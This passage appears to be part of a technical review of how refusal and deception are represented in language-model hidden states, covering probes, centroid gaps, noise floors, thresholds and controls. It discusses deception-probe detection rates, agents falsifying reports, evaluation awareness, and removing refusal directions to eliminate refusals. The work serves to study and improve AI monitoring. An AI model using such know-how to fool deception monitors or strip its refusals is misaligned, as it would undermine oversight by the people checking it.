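The score measures how far one direction has rotated, and a fall from 1 to 0.82 means it turned by about 35 degrees. Rotating every hidden state in a model by 35 degrees could produce the same fall without changing the distances between states, the centroid gaps or the number of dimensions the states occupy. A new probe trained on the rotated states would work as well as one trained on the original states. The score therefore can't show that separation was lost, and Liu and colleagues report no probe or centroid gap that could.

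It doesn't show compression either. Liu and colleagues write that variance became increasingly concentrated in the leading direction, which would be compression, but their table of results gives only the rotation and the false refusals. The third direction is also hard to track reliably, because a small change in the data can rotate it into the fourth if the two have similar variance. A comparison with other training data does suggest the rotation is real, since a model trained only on safety data had a similarity of 0.84 to a shared reference, while models trained on general data stayed above 0.98.

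Their remedy makes the compression account harder to accept. They added a term to the training objective that, according to their summary, penalises concentrated variance. But the published formula is minus the share of variance in the top few directions, so minimising it rewards concentration, which is also how they describe it elsewhere. The model trained with this term rose from 0.51 to 0.86 on a false-refusal benchmark where higher is better. If they used the published formula, encouraging compression reduced false refusals.

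A false-refusal rate of 63% is puzzling for a model fine-tuned without safety data. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters refused at most 17% of harmless prompts from the same benchmark. Liu and colleagues show that the geometry and the measured behaviour both shift as safety data increases, but any two quantities that follow the share of safety data will correlate, whether or not one causes the other.

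### Stable rank and the wording of refusals

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, from August 2026, measures concentration directly, in the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model. It places each refused prompt's shift from the harmless centroid in one row of a matrix and calculates the matrix's stable rank:

stable rank = total squared length of the rows / squared length along the single strongest direction

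The stable rank of the shifts is 1 if they all lie on one line and 10 if they spread equally over ten perpendicular directions. For 60 refused prompts from each of several datasets, it was only about 1 to 3.

This looks like strong compression, but the choice of starting point matters. The shifts start from the harmless centroid and not from the refusals' own centroid, so a large gap between the two lowers the stable rank by itself. Suppose that refusals vary equally in 100 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1, and that their centroid is a distance g from the harmless centroid. With many prompts:

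stable rank ≈ (g² + 100) / (g² + 1)

The stable rank is 100 at g = 0 and about 2 at g = 10, even though the refusals are equally spread out around their centroid in both cases. The low stable rank in OLMo-2 could therefore reflect a large shift that all refusals share. Such a shift would make refusals easy to separate from harmless prompts, which is the opposite of lost separation.

The study attributes the low rank to repetitive wording. When every refusal in the training data begins with the same word, each example pushes the hidden states in a similar direction. The stable rank of the first-word targets is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common opening, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. To test whether varied openings also raise the stable rank of the hidden states, the study fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse the same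 40 harmless chemistry questions, using between 1 and 16 different openings. It compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time and found that more varied openings gave a higher stable rank.

This is the best evidence that the wording of refusals affects compression, though it comes from one small model. A smaller average shift would also raise the stable rank, so it would help to know the rank around the refusals' own centroid.

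Other results count against the idea that all refusals shrink to a point or a line. *LLM2Vec-Gen* (2026) describes a method that represents a query by the response a model would give. It reports an average cosine similarity of 0.377 between refusals of different malicious queries and 0.519 between the queries themselves. The refusals were less alike because they mentioned the specific topic, whereas interchangeable refusals should be more alike than the queries. The method's own embeddings of the queries were slightly more alike than a baseline's (0.668 against 0.613), but far from identical.

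Joad and colleagues found that removing one direction derived from safety refusals eliminated nearly all refusals in some harmful categories. In categories unrelated to safety, such as incomplete requests, the models still refused about 30% to 50% of the time. One direction may therefore be enough to account for many safety refusals, but not for every kind of refusal.

### Training methods and checkpoints

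Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of training methods shows that the shape of a gap can be a poor predictor of behaviour. The table gives the normalised centroid gap and the behaviour of the two models in which training with written safety reasoning produced no sharp peak.

| Model and training | Gap across layers | Harmful answers to StrongREJECT | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | Peaks in layers 22–27 | 34.3% | 59.6% |
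| Llama-3.1-8B, with reasoning | Rises gradually | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | Peaks in layers 22–27 | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, supervised | Peaks in layers 22–30 | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, with reasoning | Rises gradually | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, preference | Peaks in layers 22–30 | 3.8% | 32.0% |

The models trained with reasoning had flatter curves but were not measurably worse than the supervised ones at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which is evidence against reading a flatter curve as a weaker distinction. In Llama, they gave fewer harmful answers and wrongly refused fewer harmless requests. In Qwen, they wrongly refused far fewer harmless requests, though the difference in harmful answers is within the margin of error. On a second set of adversarial prompts, the two methods gave similar results in both models. A reasoning model may also make its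 decision after the prompt, and this measurement doesn't cover that stage.

The three methods also produced different refusal directions. The directions from ordinary supervised training and preference optimisation were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning. A monitor that kept using an old direction after retraining could therefore show a smaller gap when refusal had only moved to another direction.

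Across 39 public training checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts rotated most between the end of pretraining and the first round of supervised fine-tuning, then changed little. Directions for seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, remained related but distinct. The distinction between harmful and harmless prompts was still easy to detect after fine-tuning, so this is another case in which the direction rotated without the distinction being lost.

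Harmful and harmless prompts were almost perfectly separable at the earliest checkpoints, before the model had learned anything, because they used different words. High separability alone is therefore not evidence that a model has learned to represent harm. Rewriting the test prompts with other vocabulary cut the AUROC in some categories to between 0.6 and 0.8. When the harmless prompts kept the structure of the harmful ones, the AUROC began near chance and rose during training. The spread within both groups also shrank by orders of magnitude, mostly early in training. This tightening of the whole space can improve separation even if the centroids get no farther apart.

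In the smaller OLMo-2, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* found hardly any refusals in the base model and a working refusal direction after supervised fine-tuning. Later training stages barely changed the direction, its length or the stable rank. But removing the direction reduced refusals much more in the later models, so models with nearly the same measured geometry can depend on the direction to different degrees.

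### Evidence of disconnection

The evidence is stronger for disconnection than for the other two kinds of collapse. Models can represent harmfulness without refusing. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models kept their harmfulness signal after learning to accept harmful instructions, but the signal largely stopped influencing their behaviour.

Reasoning models may show a related failure within a single response. *First Token Matters* compares three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary chat models from the same families. It projects their hidden states onto refusal vectors taken from the chat models. The reasoning models' refusal signal partly matched that of the chat models while they read a harmful prompt, but it dropped sharply at the first generated token. Relative to the size of the signal, the gap between the paired models widened by 189% for the 8B Llama model, 100%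 for the 14B Qwen model and 20% for the 7B Qwen model.

The study tested whether the drop matters by making two of the models start their reasoning with a safety-related word. Harmful answers fell from 37% to 4% in the Llama model and from 49% to 20% in the 7B Qwen model. Adding the refusal direction at that token had a similar effect. The later stages of these models evidently still respond to a refusal signal, so the failure seems to be in carrying that signal over from the prompt.

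The size of the drop is harder to interpret. Part of it may come from stock openers such as "Okay" rather than a change in the decision. The 7B Qwen model also had the smallest drop but gave more harmful answers than the Llama model. The study compared the Qwen model with a general chat model, which was a less exact match because DeepSeek had distilled the Qwen model from a mathematics model.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) places the failure at the end of the reasoning. In models that performed poorly on safety tests, scores from a probe trained to predict refusal held steady through most of the chain of thought, then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no fall. The two studies differ on where the signal fails, perhaps because this one trained a probe and the other used fixed vectors from another model. In both, a refusal signal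 exists before the model gives a harmful answer, which is evidence against lost separation in these models.

### The search for lost separation

None of these studies shows lost separation. The closest candidate is the 1.5-billion-parameter model on which Boxo and colleagues' deception probe did no better than chance. But the probe was linear, the model may have lacked the information to answer correctly, and no earlier measurement showed that the model had ever represented the difference.

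A convincing demonstration of collapse would compare the same model before and after a change in training, using groups of completions matched in topic and wording. Linear and nonlinear probes at every layer would have to separate the groups before the change and fail to do so after it. The same probes would also have to keep detecting another distinction that the change should not affect, to show that the method still worked.

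## How measurement can make a gap look small

A small gap between refusals and other completions can come from the measurement as well as from the model. Averaging over the wrong tokens, mislabelling examples or collecting too few of them can shrink a real difference. Other flaws create a false difference, for instance when the two groups of prompts cover different topics. Both kinds of error can affect the same study and partly cancel, so correcting only one can make the estimate worse.

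### The gap that chance produces

Two samples from the same population almost never have exactly the same centroid. Suppose a researcher draws n_A hidden states from group A and n_B from group B. For one feature with variance v, the mean of n states misses the true mean by a random error with variance v/n. Adding these variances over all features gives tr(Σ)/n, where Σ is the group's covariance matrix and tr(Σ), its trace, is the total variance. The errors in the two centroids are independent, so their variances add:

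expected squared distance between sample centroids = squared distance between true means + tr(Σ_A)/n_A + tr(Σ_B)/n_B

If the two groups have the same true mean, only the last two terms remain, and their sum is the noise floor. Subtracting an estimate of this floor from the observed squared distance corrects the inflation, though the result can be negative when the true gap is small.

Sampling noise makes centroid distances too large on average, but it can still make one gap look small next to another. Xu's signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared distance by the combined scatter of the two groups. If scatter means total variance and both groups have the same amount, then:

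noise floor of the ratio = (1/n_A + 1/n_B) / 2

The floor is 0.1 with ten examples per group and 0.001 with 1,000. Suppose one model rarely complies with harmful requests, so it yields only ten usable completions of each kind, while another yields 1,000 of each. Even if neither model separates the groups, the ratio will be about 100 times larger for the first. A researcher who ignored the floor might conclude that the second model had lost a distinction between the groups.

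Xu doesn't report a noise floor, but the group sizes are enough to calculate one. With 33 harmful completions and 526 refusals in the training data, the floor is (1/33 + 1/526) / 2, or about 0.016. The observed peak of 0.275 is 17 times as high, and subtracting the floor leaves 0.259.

This calculation assumes equal scatter, but the harmful completions were probably more scattered than the refusals. If they had four times the total variance, the floor would be 0.025. It can't exceed 1/33, or 0.030, its value if the refusals didn't vary at all. Choosing the layer with the highest ratio also raises the floor somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain a gap at least nine times as large. Sampling noise therefore probably doesn't explain the gap, although a difference in topic could still contribute to it.

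Researchers often estimate the floor by shuffling the labels and recalculating the ratio. Here, shuffling would give about 0.016 regardless of the true scatter, because shuffled groups have equal scatter on average. Shuffling can therefore set the floor too low when the groups are unequal.

A ratio near the noise floor doesn't show that the groups overlap. In the earlier two-feature example, one quiet feature separated the groups by four standard deviations, yet the true ratio was 0.10, no larger than the floor for ten examples per group.

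### Unequal reference groups

Nearest-neighbour distances also depend on group size, and the effect can be estimated. If the states vary in m dimensions, the distance to the nearest few of n examples shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/m). Distances to Xu's harmful group are therefore too large, compared with distances to the refusals, by a factor of about:

(526 / 33)^(1/m)

The inflation factor is 1.32 for ten dimensions and 1.15 for twenty. On average, harmful test responses lay only 2% farther from the harmful group than from the refusals. The inflation exceeds 2% whenever the number of dimensions, m, is below about 125, so with groups of equal size the harmful completions would probably lie closer to one another than to refusals. The formula is rough for a group of 33, since five neighbours make up 15% of it. One could check this directly by drawing 33 refusals at random, measuring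 the distances again and repeating this many times.

The inflation lowers the scores of refusals and harmful completions alike, so it affects the detector's AUROC less than its classifications at a fixed cutoff. With a cutoff of zero, which assigns each response to the nearer group, the average harmful completion in Xu's test set would count as a refusal.

Unequal group sizes in the test set also affect precision. Harmful completions made up only 14 of Xu's 240 test responses, about 6%, and only a third of the detector's alarms were correct. With as many harmful completions as refusals, the same hit and false-alarm rates would give a precision of 89%. The hit rate is also uncertain, since 13 out of 14 is compatible with a true rate from 66% to almost 100%.

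### Diluting a real difference

Averaging over tokens can hide a difference that appears at only one of them. Suppose two groups differ by four standard deviations (d = 4) at one token, for an AUROC of 0.998, and not at all at seven others. Averaging over the eight tokens divides the difference in means by eight. If the variation is independent across tokens, averaging also reduces the spread, so d falls to 4/√8, or 1.4, and the AUROC to 0.84. If the variation is the same at every token, as it might be when it comes from the topic, the spread doesn't change, so d falls to 0.5 and the AUROC to 0.64.

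Reading hidden states at only one token can hide a gap. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states distinguish prompts that resemble evaluations from prompts that resemble ordinary use. At the last prompt token, five of six models separated the two kinds best in their middle or late layers. The sixth, Nemotron3-49B, separated them only in the first few layers and stayed near chance after that, so the study also reports an average over all prompt tokens for this model. A researcher who read only the last token in a late layer might have concluded that Nemotron's hidden states don't distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

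Labelling errors move the two centroids together. If a share a of group A really belongs in group B, and a share b of group B belongs in group A, then:

observed difference between centroids = (1 − a − b) × true difference

In the deception dataset that Cooney and colleagues checked, the disputed labels made up 34% of the lies and 13% of the honest replies. If every disputed label were wrong, the measured distance between the centroids would be 53% of the true distance, and the squared distance would be 28% of its true value. A perfect detector would then have an AUROC of only 0.77.

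Some labelling errors can make the gap look larger. For example, a phrase matcher that counts every response containing "I'm sorry" as a refusal makes the groups differ more in wording than in behaviour.

Scarce data can make a probe fail even when the groups are far apart. With few examples, a mean-difference probe points partly along the true difference and partly along random noise. For p independent features with equal variance, n examples per group and a true separation of d, its separation on new data is about:

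d on new data ≈ d² / √(d² + 2p/n)

A probe trained on too few examples can make two groups look less separable than they are. A true d of 3 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.98, but with 2,048 independent features, a probe would reach only about 0.75 if trained on 50 examples per group, and 0.96 if trained on 1,000. Real features are correlated, so the loss is usually smaller, but it is worst for outcomes the model rarely produces. Kazei found only 28 refusals among Qwen3-1.7B's answers to TriviaQA questions. The refusal probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by 16 points on average, but the margin ranged from −3 to 32 points depending on which of the other answers were in the sample. Llama 3.2 3B refused 252 times on the same dataset, and its margin stayed between 23 and 30 points.

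### Creating a difference the model doesn't make

Differences in topic and wording are the most common source of false separation. Noël trained a classifier on only the words in Arditi and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts, and it separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993. Prompt length alone gave 0.799. A probe that scores 0.99 on these prompts may therefore be detecting vocabulary. Topic can also make a gap look too small. When each group covers many topics, the variation between topics increases the spread within each group, which lowers any ratio of the distance between groups to that spread. Matching every refused prompt with a similar answered one reduces both problems.

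Choosing the best layer after seeing the results favours layers that did well by chance. To measure this effect, Kazei shuffled the labels and repeated the search. The best probe still beat a classifier based on the question's words by 0.6 points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in 5% of the shuffles. A one-point margin is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states contain information beyond the question's words.

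The location of the best layer can be just as unreliable. When Noël resampled the prompts in a published study of evaluation awareness, the best layer typically moved across 26% of the model's layers, and in one case across 83%. Fixing a layer in advance avoids the inflation but may miss the gap. A better method is to choose the layer on one set of examples and measure separation on another.

The measured separation also depends on the prompts used to define a direction. Noël kept the tasks the same and varied only the text that framed them as a test or as ordinary use, which gave 36 directions per model. Directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, while those from different framings averaged 0.37. In four Qwen2.5 models, separation rose with model size for 21 of the framings and fell for the other 15. Differences between the models accounted for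 only 0.8% of the variance in the scores.

A researcher using a single framing could therefore have reported either that larger models lose the distinction or that they sharpen it. Noël estimates that a fair comparison between models needs about nine or ten framings. These figures are for evaluation awareness. Researchers build refusal directions in the same way, but the figures don't show how strongly those directions depend on the choice of prompts.

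### Thresholds

A detection rate depends on the threshold as well as on separation. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the Apollo probe's threshold, its detection rate fell from at least 96% to 73.2%. The released code had set the threshold at the score that 1% of all tokens in the ordinary responses exceeded, when it should have used the score that 1% of the response averages exceeded.

The direction of this error is surprising because individual tokens normally vary more than averages do, which should make the token-based threshold higher and cause it to miss more lies. The error may have gone the other way because the highest-scoring ordinary responses were short. For example, if 98 responses had 100 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two responses had five tokens each, all scoring 1, a threshold just above 0 would flag only 10 of the 9,810 tokens (0.1%) but 2% of the responses.

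The correction changed the threshold but not the probe's scores. If those scores followed normal distributions with equal spread, a 96% detection rate at 1% false alarms would imply a d of 4.1, and a 73.2% rate would imply 2.9. Inferring separation from these detection rates would therefore suggest a large loss even though nothing in the model had changed, a problem that AUROC avoids.

*AgentDecept* sets the threshold of its probe for falsified reports using false alarms per neutral turn, but it reports detections per transcript, scoring each transcript by its highest-scoring token. Transcripts in the benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms on different turns were independent, a rate of 1% per turn would flag about 15% of honest transcripts of that length, and 5% per turn would flag 56%.

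The results also change quickly with the threshold. The probe caught 7 of 37 deceptive transcripts at the 1% setting, 21 at 2% and all 37 at 5%. The same scores can therefore make the signal look weak or perfect if only one setting is reported.

### Controls

A prompt-only baseline, such as Kazei's, shows how much of a probe's success could come from the wording of the request. *Structured but Silent* (2026) makes the comparison harder for text classifiers by using 220 queries with misleading surface cues. Probes on Llama 3.1 8B were 79% accurate at identifying the capability each query required, compared with 62% for classifiers based on word sequences or sentence embeddings.

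A probe's lead over a baseline can look small because the baseline leaves little room for improvement. In Kazei's comparison of refusals and confabulations, the probe's lead on Llama was only 2.2 points, but the prompt-only classifier was right 93.6% of the time. The probe made about a third fewer errors than the classifier on Llama, 41% fewer on Qwen and half as many on Gemma. The three models look much more alike when compared by the reduction in errors, though Llama's figure is uncertain because the probe's lead there was within the variation between test samples.

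Even if a probe on the model's hidden states does no better than a classifier that reads only the prompt, the model may still represent the distinction, because it reads the same prompt and may base its decision on the same words. A prompt-only baseline is too weak a control for hidden states from the response, because the response's own words usually reveal whether it is a refusal. Comparing completions with identical wording, as Al Zami and colleagues did, is a better test for those states.

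Training a probe on shuffled labels shows how well the procedure does when there is nothing to find. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels and leaves the hidden states and test labels unchanged. A probe trained this way should score at chance on the test data. If it doesn't, something is probably wrong with the procedure.

A more careful shuffle can isolate a particular confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether the model will succeed from its hidden state at a given point in the reasoning. Success depends partly on how far the reasoning has progressed, so a probe could do well by detecting only the position. The control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each one. The real probes beat these controls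 in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. For refusals, a researcher could shuffle labels within each topic, and the real probe's lead would then reflect what it detects beyond the topic.

Random-direction controls replace the learned direction with an arbitrary one. Some random directions will separate the groups fairly well by chance, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* tries several and uses the best as a cautious baseline. Noël prefers to build the control direction from the same prompts with shuffled labels, since a purely random direction may behave differently across layers. Only 3 of 11 combinations of model and concept (evaluation awareness or refusal) beat this control by two standard deviations. The refusal AUROCs were already close to 1 and could hardly have risen further, so this result doesn't show that the refusal signal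 is weak.

Other controls replace the hidden states. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) fits the same classifier to a table of random numbers of the same size, to check whether it can score well on unrelated features. It also fits the classifier to hidden states from before training, which shows how much of the distinction comes from the input alone. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* instead uses a random projection, which compresses each hidden state to 64 random combinations of its features. These combinations still contain information about the label, so a high score on them doesn't suggest that the probe is faulty.

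### Testing whether a direction matters

Steering needs random controls as well, since any large enough push can change what a model writes. Kazei pushed Qwen's hidden states away from refusal on 30 questions that the model normally refused. When the push was about a third as long as a typical hidden state, the three learned directions left between 6 and 12 refusals, while random or shuffled-label directions left 29 or 30. At 1.2 times the typical length, one random direction turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers.

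The effect of removing a direction is harder to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) studied small models that track a running quantity, such as whether the number of 1s so far is odd. Removing a probe's direction left the information in place, and a newly trained probe did as well as the original (in one model, 0.988 after removal and 0.987 before). Jiang explains this with the example of a state that stores the same label twice, as (y, y). A probe that reads the first number fails once that number is removed, but a new probe can read the second. The model's behaviour may collapse or stay the same, depending on which copy it uses, so neither outcome shows whether the model needs the information.

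Removing the mean difference, by contrast, leaves little linear signal for a new probe to detect. "Removing the refusal direction" can therefore have different results depending on whether the direction comes from a probe's weights or from the difference between class means.

Jiang instead keeps removing probe directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compares the damage with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy on the task this way, but less than 3% when the directions were random. One of them had lost only 0.02% when a single direction was removed. These models tracked simple formal patterns, so the figures don't carry over to refusal, but the check of fitting a new probe after each removal does.

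### An ordered test for a small gap

A researcher who finds a small gap can narrow down the cause with five checks, starting with the cheapest.

1. Compare the gap with the noise floor for the actual group sizes. If there are few examples of either outcome, collect more before drawing any conclusion.
2. Train a probe that accounts for covariance, such as linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage, and test it on new examples. Choose the layer, token position and shrinkage on separate data. To check its sensitivity, take two random samples of refusals, add a shift of known size to one of them, and see whether the same procedure detects it.
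3. Subtract the performance of a prompt-only classifier trained on the same labels. For response states, compare completions with matched wording.
4. Repeat the test on other data without retraining the probe. Kazei's correctness probes kept 81% of their lead over the majority class in Llama when moved to other question sets, while the lead in Gemma became negative. Report AUROC alongside accuracy, because a transferred threshold can fail while the ranking still works.
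5. Intervene along the direction, at a strength no greater than the hidden state's own length, and compare the effect with that of random directions of equal length. After removing a direction, train a new probe to check whether the information is gone.

The results point to different explanations:

| Result | What it favours |
|---|---|
| The centroid gap is near the noise floor, but a probe beats the prompt-only classifier on several datasets | A measurement limit: the distance missed a difference that exists |
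| The gap appears after a change of token, layer or labels | A measurement limit, if the gap also appears in new data |
| The probe misses a planted shift of realistic size | Neither: the test is too weak |
| The probe only matches the prompt-only classifier, or works on a single dataset | Neither: the probe may be detecting topic or wording |
| The probe succeeds, but steering along its direction does no more than a random push | Possibly disconnection, though another direction might still work |
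| Sensitive probes of several kinds now fail on every dataset, but they succeeded before a change in training and still detect an unrelated distinction | Lost separation |

None of these results bears on compression, which needs a different measurement.

Even the result that favours lost separation does not prove it, because a probe can find only patterns it can express. Suppose one feature is positive for refusals and negative for lies when the question is about politics, and the reverse when it is about medicine. If both topics are equally common, a linear probe trained on both together finds no difference, while a separate probe for each topic would separate refusals from lies perfectly. Jiang's repeated removal has the same limitation, since it stops when linear probes fail and may leave nonlinear information behind. A more flexible probe can find more patterns but needs more data, and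 no finite set of probes can find them all.

A failed probe can support the more limited claim that any difference of the kind it could detect is probably smaller than some stated size. That size can be large when there are few examples. On a test set like Xu's, with 14 examples of one outcome and 226 of the other, a measured AUROC of 0.5 would still be compatible with a true value of about 0.66.
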